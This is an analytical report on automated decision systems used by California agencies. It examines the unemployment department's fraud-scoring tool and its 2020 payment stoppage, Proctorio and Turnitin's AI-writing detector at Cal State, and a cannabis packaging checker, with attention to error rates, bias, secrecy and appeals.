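1. The software compares the claim with outside data and looks for warning signs.
2. It applies business rules, which are instructions for turning particular findings into alerts. The department bases these on the state's unemployment insurance code.
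3. It sorts the claim into high, medium or low risk.
4. Staff review the output and can ask the claimant for more information.
5. The department decides whether the person is eligible. Someone it turns down can take the case to an administrative law judge, who can overturn the decision.

The entry lists three kinds of data: identifying details such as name, address, phone number and date of birth; criminal records; and the location of mobile devices. This list is probably incomplete. The California Employment Development Department wrote in its *Fraud Tools Assessment* (2023), an annual report to the Legislature, that the software also looks for shared email and internet addresses, claims in the names of dead people, and unusual patterns of behavior. It can map claimants and employers to find suspicious clusters, and it compares businesses with their claimants over time to find employers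 that don't exist.

The entry does not explain what the criminal records are for. The most likely use is checking whether a claimant is in jail, because the California Employment Development Department's *Fraud Tools Assessment* of February 2025 mentions screening for county and federal incarceration. People in jail normally cannot collect benefits because they are not available for work. The use of phone location is less clear, but the software may compare where people file from with where they say they live.

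The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported AB 302, says the product draws on much more data, including social media, credit reports and housing records. EPIC made the claim in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint's evidence is a proposal and a design document for an agency in Washington, DC, so California's version may use different data.

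Honest people can trigger many of these warning signs, because relatives and roommates share addresses and internet connections, and jail records can be out of date. Combining several signs should reduce such mistakes, but measuring the reduction requires a comparison with the final outcome of each claim.

Most people who apply online verify their identity through two companies, Socure and ID.me, rather than through the Thomson Reuters tool. The tool screens these applicants for other risks, such as a suspicious mailing address, and helps department staff check the identities of people who apply by phone or on paper.

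### The 2020 payment stoppage

The main official account of the stoppage is in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan adviser. According to the office, the employment department hired a fraud consultant in December 2020 to review nearly 10 million claims from the pandemic. The consultant flagged 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent, and the department stopped paying them without warning the claimants, who had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose their accounts. The department eventually confirmed 600,000 of the claims as legitimate, but these workers went several weeks without benefits.

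The office did not name the consultant in that passage. CalMatters identified the tools as Thomson Reuters' and reported that the stoppage occurred between Christmas and New Year's.

The consultant flagged about 11 percent of the claims it reviewed, and about 55 percent of the flagged claims, or 600,000, turned out to be legitimate. The false positive rate, which is the share of honest claims that a tool flags, was at least 6 percent. This minimum assumes that the other 500,000 flagged claims were all fraudulent and that the consultant missed no fraud, which would leave about 9.5 million honest claims. The rate would be higher if the consultant missed any fraud or if any of the 500,000 claims were honest. Most of the flags could be wrong even at a 6 percent rate because there were so many honest claims.

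The other 45 percent of the stopped claims were not all fraudulent. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* has a breakdown that the department gave on February 18, 2021:

| What had happened by February 2021 | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claimant verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Claimant never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Claimant started but had not finished | 10,000 |
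| Claimant gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

These figures leave about 90,000 of the 1.1 million claims unexplained. The department knew or suspected that 67,000 of the 1.1 million, about 6 percent, were fraudulent. A claimant who didn't open the email may have been a criminal using a stolen identity, or may have missed the email or found a job. Nearly 200,000 more claims were confirmed as legitimate after this count, so a claimant's silence in February was weak evidence of fraud.

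The Legislative Analyst's Office gave two more reasons why honest people might not have replied to the department's identity checks. Many had already used up their benefits, and others may have given up after failing to get their documents through. But a person who proves their identity may still be ineligible, so the department may later have found other problems with some of the 600,000 claims.

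The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2022) gave a much lower figure in a March hearing agenda, reporting that 37 percent of the people who had to verify their identity did so. That is almost exactly 409,000 out of 1.1 million, so the committee probably used the early count. It also gave the total number of suspended claims as 1.48 million, apparently because it included claims the department was checking for eligibility rather than identity.

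News stories often reduce these figures to 600,000 people. CalMatters opened its 2025 story by saying the state had used predictive technology to "deny 600,000 people unemployment benefits", although it gave the correct figures later in the story. In June 2026, it wrote in a story republished by KQED that the system had paused benefits for 600,000 Californians. The department paused 1.1 million claims and later confirmed 600,000 of them, so "denied" is the wrong word for those. It better describes the other half million, whose claimants faced losing their accounts permanently.

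### Why the department acted

California had a serious fraud problem. During the pandemic, a new federal program extended benefits to independent contractors and business owners and let them certify their own eligibility, whereas the state can check ordinary unemployment claims against employers' payroll reports. The department was also struggling with the volume of claims, which reached about 20 million during the pandemic, compared with a peak of 3.8 million a year in the Great Recession.

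By January 2021 the department had paid $114 billion in benefits. According to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State ups unemployment fraud estimate into tens of billions* (2021), the department had confirmed about $11 billion of the payments (9.7 percent) as fraudulent and was investigating about $19 billion more (17 percent).

The administration later estimated that fraud totaled about $20 billion over the whole pandemic, with 94 percent of it in the temporary federal programs and $1.3 billion in the regular state program. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the $1.3 billion was probably too high, because the department had counted claims as fraud when workers did not confirm their identity. It thought the true figure might be as little as $100 million.

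In the office's view, the department should have warned claimants and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. The best argument against this is that another 30 days of payments would have cost roughly $700 million if all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent and each paid the average regular benefit of about $330 a week. But at the same average, stopping the payments withheld about $200 million a week from the 600,000 people whose claims were legitimate. The department could pay them later, but that would not help someone with rent due in January. A shorter warning, or an immediate stop only for the most suspicious claims, would probably have been a better compromise.

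The department's director, Nancy Farias, defended its fraud controls before lawmakers in February 2022. She estimated that the state had stopped $120 billion in attempted fraud over the previous two years but had failed to stop $20 billion (KPBS, 2022). The $120 billion figure is little evidence of the scoring tool's effect. The California Employment Development Department's web page *Our Response to Fraud* credits ID.me with preventing more than $125 billion in identity fraud and attributes about $10.5 billion to Thomson Reuters for 2020 and 2021.

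Governor Newsom was then asking for tens of millions of dollars to keep the anti-fraud software running. The CalMatters column *How California mistreated its working families* (2022) reported six proposed vendor contracts. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers to reject the money. InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud* quotes the office's view that such strict controls were "not likely to be useful now that automated identity verification is in place."

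The California Employment Development Department kept the tool anyway. According to its *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2023), it expanded its contract with Thomson Reuters in 2022 to look for large criminal schemes.

### What has changed since 2020

The biggest change is that screening now comes before payment. In 2020 the department screened people it was already paying, stopped their payments and then asked for proof. By 2022 it was screening every new claim through Thomson Reuters before the first payment and giving suspicious claims an extra review. A false positive now delays a first payment instead of cutting off existing payments. This is an improvement, though a delay can still be hard on someone who has just lost a job.

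The California Employment Development Department also changed the rules behind the alerts in January 2022. The 2022 edition of its *Fraud Tools Assessment* says that this "ensures fewer legitimate customers are improperly impacted", but does not say how many fewer. A year later the department said that it regularly checks which claims turned out to be fraudulent and adjusts the rules accordingly.

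The department now says that people review all of the system's output, another apparent difference from 2020. The Legislative Analyst's Office mentioned no such review that year, and staff could hardly have examined 1.1 million claims individually in a few weeks.

Even so, this is probably an updated version of the 2020 system, not a new one. The department's yearly assessments describe continuous use since December 2020. The product names have changed, but EPIC believes "FraudCaster", "Fraud Detect" and "ID Risk Analytics" all refer to the same underlying software. The February 2025 assessment includes the tool's results for January to September 2024, so the department was using it when it answered "no" in the first survey.

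The same assessment suggests that the 2026 inventory entry is incomplete. In those nine months, the department also reviewed 1,828 disability insurance claimants and 3,321 medical providers whom the software had flagged. The entry lists only unemployment claimants as affected. The department may have stopped using the software for disability claims by then, but if it had not, the entry should have listed disability claimants and medical providers too.

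### How often the system is wrong

The department has never published a false positive rate for the tool. Its inventory entry names false positives as one of the measures it uses to monitor accuracy, but gives no number. The yearly assessments contain only the fraudulent unemployment claims that the department believes the tool "prevented":

| Period | Claims "prevented" | Estimated fraud avoided |
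|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 703,378 | $6.1 billion |
| 2021 | 247,220 | $4.4 billion |
| 2022 | 50,725 | $126 million |
| January–November 2023 | 21,837 | $62 million |
| January–September 2024 | 5,526 | $19 million |

These figures are not enough to calculate the tool's accuracy, because the department left out how many claims the tool flagged. If the tool flagged 11,000 claims to prevent the 5,526 fraudulent ones in 2024, about half the flags were wrong, and if it flagged 55,000, about 90 percent were wrong.

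The 2020 figure is also doubtful. The department had the tool for only the last month of that year, so most of the 703,378 claims presumably came from the mass screening. Yet only about 500,000 of the 1.1 million stopped claims remained unconfirmed in the end. The department may have counted everyone who had not yet verified their identity, a group of about 691,000 people in February 2021, which is close to the published number. The total could also include some other claims the department suspended at the time. If the first explanation is right, the department counted nearly 200,000 legitimate claims as fraud it had prevented.

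The department and the consulting firm Accenture planned to measure the tool's errors by comparing its results with the department's final decision on each claim. They would have put the results in a "confusion matrix", a table of correct and incorrect predictions, which would have shown the false positive rate and the share of fraud that the tool missed. The published assessments say that the department tested two samples of claimants, and conclude that the tool met needs that other processes did not. They do not include the table or any number from it. The February 2025 edition no longer mentions the test.

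The 2024 results partly support the Legislative Analyst's Office's doubts about whether the tool is still useful. The Thomson Reuters tool caught about 6 percent of the unemployment fraud for which the department gave a dollar value in those nine months. The department's own checks for multiple claims at one address and its internal identity verification each caught nearly half. The tool may still catch fraud that the other checks miss, and the smaller numbers partly reflect the end of the pandemic programs. But its errors matter more in deciding whether to keep it when it stops fewer fraudulent claims.

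On bias, the department reported only that it conducts internal reviews and would do a "thorough analysis" if it detected any. It published no comparison of flags by race, age, language or neighborhood. Such a comparison would be useful because shared addresses are probably more common among people who cannot afford to live alone.

In 2023 the State Auditor put the department on its list of high-risk agencies, partly because the department could no longer reliably estimate its improper payments. According to Courthouse News, the auditor said this made it harder to evaluate the department's fraud prevention independently.

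### Challenging a flag

Staff review should catch some false positives before the department contacts the claimant. In the remaining cases, the claimant can first correct the mistake when the department requests documents. A claimant who does not respond in time can lose the claim without anyone deciding that it was fraudulent.

During the pandemic, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims because people had not responded to requests for information, while each of its field offices had about 450 pounds of unopened mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the department's decision in 78 percent of these cases.

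In worker appeals from 2019 to 2021, the board overturned more than half of the department's decisions to deny or limit benefits, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The department has disputed the State Auditor's claim that judges often overturn its decisions. The appeal figures cover every kind of denial, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so they do not measure the scoring tool's error rate. They do show that the right to a hearing is valuable to those who use it. But most people who lost their claims over missing documents did not appeal, and a hearing cannot help someone who needs the money sooner.

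### The argument for secrecy

In May 2025, the California Employment Development Department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the 2020 algorithm, for fear of helping criminals. The refusal made little sense because the department had already disclosed the answer. Its June 2023 fraud report describes sending all unemployment claims through Thomson Reuters, and was online by February 2025, when the department linked to it in its new assessment. That assessment also names Thomson Reuters as a current tool and explains what it screens for. In 2026, the department described the tool in the inventory and named the company in a newsroom article, *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification*.

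Secrecy is easier to justify for the software's rules. If criminals knew that it flagged an address after five claims, they would file only four from each address. For this reason, California law lets the department generalize, omit or redact details of its fraud methods in its yearly assessments. The types of data are a borderline case. Someone who knows that the software uses phone location might try to fake it, but the department evidently decided that it could safely disclose this.

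A false positive rate would be much less useful to criminals, since it measures how often the tool flags honest people and does not show how to avoid a flag. The share of fraud that the tool misses is more sensitive, because a high number could encourage people to attempt fraud. The department could therefore publish the false positive rate and give legislators the share of missed fraud in the private briefings it already offers them on its assessments.

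Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. A claimant flagged by the software because of an old jail record could clear up the mistake quickly if the department explained the reason. The inventory entry does not say whether claimants learn that software scored their claim or why they have to send more documents.

Some of the secrecy comes from Thomson Reuters. EPIC found that the company kept control of the source code and its own data under most contracts, and that it had offered the system to agencies in at least 42 states. In its complaint, EPIC accused the company of unfair and deceptive practices and of violating the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that sell information about people. EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, stop the practices and seek the system's deletion.

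These are allegations by an advocacy group, and one of its main pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks. EPIC cited an accuracy rate of 46 percent, based on California's 2020 stoppage. The figure seems to count every unconfirmed claim as a correct flag, which overstates how often the tool's flags were right. It also leaves out the nearly 9 million claims that the tool did not flag, most of which were probably honest, so it does not measure overall accuracy. The evidence does support the narrower criticism that at least 55 percent of the flags were wrong.

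California's records offer more support for EPIC's complaint about control. In its 2022 assessment, the employment department wrote that some of the information it needed to evaluate its fraud tools was proprietary and that it would ask for new contract terms to get full access. In February 2025, it was still identifying "constraints and limitations" in what Thomson Reuters had told it about the algorithms and rules.

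## Exam monitoring and AI-writing detection at California State University

California State University declared Proctorio, which monitors remote exams, and Turnitin's AI writing detector, along with a hiring trial it had already dropped. A wrong flag from either Proctorio or Turnitin can lower an honest student's grade or put a misconduct finding on their record. Missed cheating also harms students who did the work, because it devalues their grades.

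### What Proctorio records

The university's entry in the California Department of Technology's inventory lists the data that Proctorio collects: face and gaze detection, sound from the student's surroundings, mouse position, IP address, browser information, and details such as name and date of birth. The entry describes the method only as "a rating of behaviors during testing."

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, a 2021 conference paper, explained the rating in more detail. They tested the software at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where it worked like this:

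1. The student installs a browser extension that monitors the camera, the microphone and activity on the computer.
2. The software measures behaviors such as leaving the exam page, copying and pasting, making noise, moving the head or eyes, and leaving the room. It also looks for a second face.
3. It weights these measurements and counts "abnormalities," which are differences from the average student in the group. The teacher can change the weights and choose which abnormalities count, even after the exam.
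4. It combines the results into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, anything up to 35 is low, and 60 or more is high.
5. The teacher gets an annotated recording and decides whether the suspicion is justified.

The same behavior can therefore get different ratings in different courses. A student with noisy roommates may stand out more in a class where everyone else has a quiet room than in one where the other students also have noisy roommates. The inventory entry does not specify which settings the campuses use, or whether the university limits how instructors can change them. According to the entry, instructors must complete training, and only authorized faculty and staff can see the reports.

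### A test with planted cheaters

Bergmans and colleagues paid 30 computer science students to take a mock exam. They asked six to cheat, preferably by technical means, and five to act nervously, to test whether fidgeting set off false alarms. The other 19 behaved normally. The cheaters held hidden audio calls with friends, looked up answers on a virtual machine (a second operating system running in a window), and used their phones.

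Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. Staff who checked the recordings without knowing anyone's role caught one of them, whom the software had locked out several times while she switched screens. They also wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students.

No recording reached the default "high" level of 60, and the two highest scores, 51 and 49, belonged to honest students. The researchers then tried settings designed to expose the people they knew had cheated. When they gave more weight to sound, six students reached 60, but three of them were honest. Three of the cheaters could not be moved into even the top fifth of scores under any settings. Another Dutch university recommends always checking the top fifth by hand.

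This is a small study, and computer science students are probably better than most at evading software. If Proctorio caught 39 percent of such cheating, it would still miss all six cheaters about 5 percent of the time. The lack of false alarms is also inconclusive, because a tool that wrongly flagged 12 percent of honest students would clear all 24 about 5 percent of the time. The participants had nothing at stake, and the software may have improved since 2021. But the result is bad enough that a university relying on Proctorio should have newer evidence of its own.

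The staff's experience also raises doubts about human review. Watching whole recordings bored them so much that they all started clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. A reviewer who works this way will rarely find cheating that the software missed. Some honest students had many highlights because of noise outside or because they kept looking down at scrap paper.

Proctorio may still deter cheating. Most participants thought it would, and the researchers compared it to a placebo that works because people believe in it. They cited a study of two online courses in which average scores fell by 10 to 20 percent after the college adopted a competing product, which suggests that some students had been cheating. Another study they cited found a gap of only 3 percent between monitored and unmonitored students and attributed it to anxiety. If deterrence is the main benefit, it is a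 reason to have a camera on during the exam, but not to treat a high suspicion level as good evidence against a particular student.

The university's research summary in the inventory includes none of this. It lists four findings: online monitoring saves students travel, works on slow internet connections, fits into existing learning software, and is generally popular with students. The alternatives are too expensive, according to the entry. The Twente experiment partly supports the points about convenience, since all 30 students managed to take the exam and about three-quarters thought Proctorio was suitable for remote assessment. However, these students were volunteers, and the researchers described the wider student body's attitude as overwhelmingly negative. AB 302 calls for research on how well a system works, which for Proctorio mainly means whether it can tell cheating from honest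 behavior, and the entry includes no finding on that.

### Face detection and privacy

Face detection can fail more often for some students than for others. In 2021 a student researcher, Lucy Satheesan, tested the face-detection models that Proctorio appeared to use and reported that they failed to find a face in more than half of the photos of Black people. If the software cannot find a student's face, the student may appear to have left the room. Her test used still photos and is several years old, so it does not show how the current product performs in an exam. The CalMatters story that KQED republished in June also mentioned evidence of bias in systems for high-stakes tests. The university's entry reports no comparison by skin tone.

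Remote monitoring also puts a camera in the student's home. In August 2022 a federal judge in Ohio ruled, in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, that a public university had carried out an unreasonable search by making a student scan his bedroom before an exam. The ruling does not bind courts in California, but the same constitutional limit on searches applies to Cal State because it is also a public university. Proctorio offers a room scan, and the inventory entry does not specify whether campuses use it. Any that do would probably lose little by turning it off. The Twente reviewers found it "not a very useful feature" because students moved the camera too quickly or did not show their desks.

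A 2022 California law, SB 1172, generally prohibits proctoring companies from collecting, keeping or using more personal information than they need to provide the service. It is still debatable whether a company needs gaze data, especially if the data does not help it detect cheating.

The entry lists encryption and restricted access as security controls. These protect the recordings, but the browser extension is a separate risk. Computest's *Students vulnerable to hackers due to unsecured software* (2022) describes a flaw in Proctorio that could have let criminals into students' online accounts. Proctorio fixed it quickly after the researchers reported it.

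### How Turnitin's detector scores an essay

Turnitin built its business on plagiarism software, which compares an essay with websites and older papers and shows the instructor any matching source. An AI-written essay usually has no source to match, so Turnitin's newer AI detector looks for statistical patterns. A language model generates text by repeatedly selecting a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's.

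Turnitin (2024) explained the method in a white paper on the version it released in December 2023. The company trained a model on student writing and AI-generated text. To score an essay, the software:

1. divides it into overlapping passages of about five to ten sentences, moving forward one sentence at a time;
2. gives each passage a score between 0 (very unlikely to be AI) and 1 (very likely);
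3. averages the scores of all the passages that contain a given sentence, and labels the sentence as AI-written if the average is above a cutoff;
4. labels the whole document as AI-generated if more than 20 percent of its sentences are over the cutoff.

A score of 60 percent means that the detector attributes about 60 percent of the text to AI, not that there is a 60 percent chance the student used AI. The university encourages this misreading in its inventory entry by describing the tool as one that "quantifies the likelihood" that AI created a piece of work.

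Turnitin chose the 20 percent threshold because it found more false positives below that level. Also because of false positives, it announced in a 2023 update from its chief product officer that it would mark low scores with an asterisk and raise the minimum length for scoring from 150 words to 300. It changed how it counted introductions and conclusions after finding that they produced more false positives.

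### How often the detector is wrong

The white paper includes these results from the company's own tests:

| Documents tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student papers from before 2019 | 719,877 | Wrongly flagged 0.51% |
| Human essays by English learners | Part of a set of about 9,000 | Wrongly flagged 0.86% |
| Human essays by native speakers | Part of the same set | Wrongly flagged 0.87% |
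| AI-written and mixed documents | 2,970 | Caught 91% |
| Text from GPT-4 | 7,610 | Caught 77% |
| AI text rewritten by a paraphrasing tool | 1,768 | Caught 78% |

The test on old papers is the most convincing, because it is very large and the papers predate the AI models that students use to cheat. But the false positive rate was about 70 percent higher on the smaller set of essays, so the rate evidently depends on the kind of writing. Students before 2019 also didn't have today's AI-based grammar checkers, so the test can't measure how often detectors flag students' own writing after they edit it with one. Joshua Hurst, a student at Cal State Northridge, said in CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025) that Turnitin had flagged an assignment he wrote himself and then cleaned up with Grammarly.

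The catch rates are a less reliable guide to current performance. Turnitin generated much of the AI text itself, using models that are now several generations old. The detector caught 99 percent of the text from Llama 2 but only 77 percent from GPT-4. Turnitin has presumably updated the detector since, but new models can produce text that an existing detector does not recognize. CalMatters reported that the software misses much of the AI writing it scans, partly because Turnitin has made it less likely to flag text to avoid accusing honest students.

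Turnitin also cites three outside studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which its detector produced no false positives. The studies tested an older version, and a perfect result is weak evidence unless the sample is large. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent would correctly classify all 50 essays in a set of human-written work about 60 percent of the time.

Other institutions are more skeptical. Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State University, announced in February 2026 that the university had canceled Turnitin's AI detector. He wrote in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026) that the company claimed a false positive rate of 1 to 2 percent, which is higher than the figure in the white paper. He added that other studies had found higher rates, especially for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language.

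Concern about second-language writers goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labeled more than half of the essays as AI-written. Turnitin's detector was not one of the seven, and the white paper's figures for English learners and native speakers are almost identical, so the Stanford result should not be applied to Turnitin without further evidence. The university's entry mentions "external studies" that found problems with non-native writing but does not name the studies or the detectors they tested.

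Turnitin's result comes from the company's test of its own product on essays from research collections. Cal State could run a better test by collecting supervised, handwritten essays from its own students, typing them up and checking how often the current detector flags each group. The entry reports no such test. The university acknowledges that AI detection is "imperfect" but doesn't say the same about Proctorio.

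### What the error rates mean for 10,000 essays

Suppose that students at an invented campus submit 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. The detector catches 85 percent of these, or 850, and misses 150. The number of wrong flags depends on how often it flags the 9,000 honest essays:

| False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 850 | 45 | 5% |
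| 1% | 850 | 90 | 10% |
| 4% | 850 | 360 | 30% |

As with the unemployment claims, honest cases far outnumber dishonest ones, so the share of flags that are wrong is much higher than the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, about one in ten flagged students did not use AI, and at 4 percent, about three in ten did not.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students use AI. If AI wrote only 300 of the 10,000 essays, the detector would correctly flag 255 of them and, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, wrongly flag 97 of the others. More than a quarter of its flags would be wrong, even with the same error rates. A flag is therefore weaker evidence in a class where few students use AI.

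The example roughly matches what Turnitin reported in the tool's first months. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023), the detector attributed at least a fifth of the text to AI in 10.3 percent of 65 million papers. In the example, it flags 9.4 percent of papers at a 1 percent false positive rate. Students probably use AI more now, so a smaller share of flags would be wrong, provided the tool can still detect text from current models.

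A low rate can also produce many mistakes. Washington State scanned 148,547 assessments in the fall of 2024, and Davis calculated that a 1 percent rate would produce about 1,485 wrong flags. This figure is slightly too high because it treats every assessment as human-written, but the true number would still be large for one semester at one university. Cal State's entry does not give the number of essays its campuses scan or the number the detector flags.

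### Which campuses have the detector, and what it costs

Turnitin enabled its AI-writing detector for all customers in 2023 as a free trial. Alvarado (2024), in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*, told instructors at San Francisco State that they would lose the detector when the trial ended on June 1, 2024, because Turnitin was making it a paid extra.

That date helps show that the university very probably should have declared the tool in the first inventory. San Francisco State had the detector for about nine months of the year that the first survey covered, and the flag in Hurst's case at Northridge came in the spring of 2024. Both campuses answered the survey without declaring the detector, possibly because their information officers overlooked a free feature of the plagiarism software.

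The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025) describes the contract Cal State signed with Turnitin in March 2024. In the contract's second year, the basic plagiarism checker cost $2.71 per student, and a version with AI detection cost $3.19. Only six campuses bought the upgrade. Leslie Kennedy, an assistant vice chancellor, then told Turnitin that other campuses wanted the detector but could not afford it. The company offered a systemwide discount, and Kennedy's office paid about $100,200 to give 16 more campuses access.

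That makes 22 campuses, which fits CalMatters' finding that every campus except Cal Poly San Luis Obispo was using Turnitin in 2025. San Francisco State therefore probably got the detector back. Cal Poly had spent $171,000 on Turnitin since 2020 but canceled its whole contract in 2024 because too few instructors used it to justify the cost.

Cal State paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, out of more than $1.1 million for Turnitin that year. This is a small sum for such a large university, and far less than the $17 million that CalMatters reported it paid OpenAI for access to ChatGPT, so the cost alone is not a strong argument against the detector. It is more awkward that administrators in the chancellor's office and at Northridge, who sometimes teach, told CalMatters they don't use Turnitin in their own courses.

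Some universities are leaving Turnitin for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The University of Southampton's staff notice, *Turnitin*, says the company planned new terms allowing it to train AI on students' work. Turnitin has postponed the change but intends to revisit it, so Southampton will not renew its contract after the 2026–27 academic year. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew.

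Turnitin requires colleges to grant it a perpetual license to student papers, and it used its collection of papers to develop its AI detector. According to Cal State's inventory entry, Turnitin must follow campus data protection standards. The entry does not mention the license or whether the company could train other AI products on the papers.

### What a human reviewer can check

According to the inventory entry, university practices "require human review of all flagged submissions before disciplinary action." How much this protects students depends on what the reviewer does.

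A reviewer can check a plagiarism match by comparing the passages with the source and seeing whether the student cited it properly, but an AI flag comes with only a percentage and highlighted sentences. Rereading the essay for signs of AI may not help much. Davis cited research in which even people with extensive experience with AI mistook 4 percent or more of human writing for AI-generated text.

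Such a reviewer could still be very useful if their mistakes were independent of the detector's. In the example with a 1 percent false positive rate, they would then confirm only about four of the 90 wrong flags. The real number would probably be higher, because a plain, formulaic style can mislead a person as well as the software, and a reviewer who has already seen "100 percent AI" is unlikely to read with an open mind.

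Human reviewers may also be biased. In a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white and Latino teenagers to say that teachers had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. The researchers attributed this partly to teachers' bias. The survey relied on teenagers' own accounts and was not limited to Turnitin, so it does not show what happens at Cal State. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human review makes a process fairer.

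A good review requires evidence beyond the detector's result. Adam Kaiserman, who teaches English at College of the Canyons, a community college near Los Angeles, told CalMatters that the best clues are invented quotations and sources, which Turnitin isn't good at catching. Instructors can check those in a library, compare the essay with the student's earlier work, look at drafts and editing history, or ask the student to explain the argument in person.

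In its entry, the university lists oral exams and in-class writing as alternatives to the detector, but objects that they take too many resources. That is a fair objection to examining everyone, but a much weaker one if instructors speak only to students whose work the detector has flagged. In the example, that means 940 conversations instead of 10,000.

Washington State University's professors objected when it dropped Turnitin's AI detector, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). Some had found a flag useful as a prompt to compare an essay with the student's earlier writing or look for more concrete evidence. The professors also complained that the administration had justified the cancellation largely by citing misuse that its rules already banned.

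But the ban did not prevent the misuse. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases before Washington State's academic integrity boards ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only the detector's result. These students still went through an accusation and a hearing. Cal State's entry includes no comparable figure, so it is unclear how often its reviewers reject a flag or look for other evidence.

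Even a correct flag does not prove misconduct. Jasmine Ruys, who handles student conduct cases at College of the Canyons, described students who thought they were following the rules because another college had installed Grammarly on their computers. A reviewer has to find out what the student did and what the instructor allowed, since a detection score doesn't show either.

### How students can appeal

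The inventory entry for Proctorio says that students can appeal grades and reports of cheating. The Turnitin entry describes a broader process, in which students can challenge any academic integrity action, present evidence and seek an independent review. It does not say who conducts that review, how strong the evidence against a student must be, or whether the student can see the detector's report.

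The promise of human review also applies only before "disciplinary action." An instructor who gives an essay a zero without reporting the student may not count that as discipline. Hurst's professor didn't lower his grade, but Hurst worried that another professor might have. A student whose grade was lowered this way would have to rely on the ordinary grade appeal that the university mentions for Proctorio.

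A recent case in New York shows that a process can seem adequate as written and still fail. In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University, submitted a history essay that he had worked on with a tutor. His professor gave it a zero and reported him after Turnitin's AI detector scored it at 100 percent. Newby denied using AI to write the essay and submitted results from two other detectors that found no AI writing. The university found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

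Judge Marber annulled the finding against Newby in January 2026 and ordered Adelphi to clear his record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The professor had told Newby by email that he expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible by default. So the professor and the office had each relied on the other's judgment. Adelphi also ignored the other detectors' results and denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and the same official issued the finding and handled the appeal.

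Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, and the decision does not bind California courts. Adelphi is also a private university, and New York mainly requires private universities to act rationally and follow their own rules. But the flaws in Adelphi's process would be just as damaging at Cal State. A rule requiring human review can be satisfied without anyone investigating if each person assumes that someone else has checked the evidence.

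Students have started collecting evidence in case they are accused of using AI. Hurst now runs his work through two detectors before he submits it. Nilka Desiree Abbas, a native Spanish speaker whose community college professor gave her a zero for supposedly using ChatGPT, photographed her progress on later assignments. Her photos are better evidence than detector results, because a second detector can be wrong for the same reasons as the first. A university that uses AI detection could tell all students at the start of a course to keep their drafts, so that anyone it wrongly accuses has evidence.

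## Borderline systems: a packaging checker, a hiring trial and seven withdrawn entries

Besides Proctorio and Turnitin, California State University declared a hiring tool that one campus had already abandoned. The Department of Cannabis Control declared a packaging checker it described as still in development. Both stayed in the second inventory, while six other agencies withdrew seven systems they had initially declared. These nine cases show that agencies interpreted the same definition differently.

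### The packaging checker

California prohibits cannabis packaging that is attractive to children, and its Department of Cannabis Control built the Cannabis Product Image Analyzer (CPIA) to help apply the rule. A user uploads a picture of a package, and an OpenAI model assesses it using a prompt that refers directly to the department's regulations. According to the department's *About CPIA*, the model is GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.1 as a backup, and the user gets a report on each image.

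The department planned for its staff to use the checker as a second opinion when reviewing packages, and for businesses to use it to check a design before paying for printing.

The "in development" label was out of date when the inventory came out. In an early 2026 progress update to the California State Auditor, the cannabis department wrote that it had finished the staff version in November 2025 and was using it in desk reviews of possible violations. Lange, in *California Cannabis Regulators Launch AI Packaging Compliance Tool*, reported that a public test version followed on June 8, 2026, four days before the Department of Technology released the inventory. The entry may have been accurate when the cannabis department wrote it, but by June the state was probably using seven high-risk systems, not six, under the agencies' own classifications.

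The staff version easily fits most of the legal definition. It classifies a package as potentially compliant or not, and staff consider the result before they decide. Penalties can include fines and the suspension or revocation of a license, according to the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Cannabis products that are attractive to children are prohibited*. The California State Auditor's *Unclear Rules and Insufficient Enforcement Hamper Its Ability to Identify Packaging* (2025) found that few businesses with repeated compliance actions had received anything worse than a notice to comply. Even so, an official finding of a violation is a legal effect.

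It is harder to say whether the analyzer affects "natural persons", because a cannabis license often belongs to a company. The department named "business owner(s)" as the people affected, which makes sense for a small shop whose owner could lose their livelihood, but less so for a large corporation.

The public version probably wouldn't qualify by itself. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *FAQ* states that the tool does not determine compliance and that the department never receives the images or results. The tool therefore helps a business decide what to print and does not assist a state decision.

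### What "very comparable" could mean

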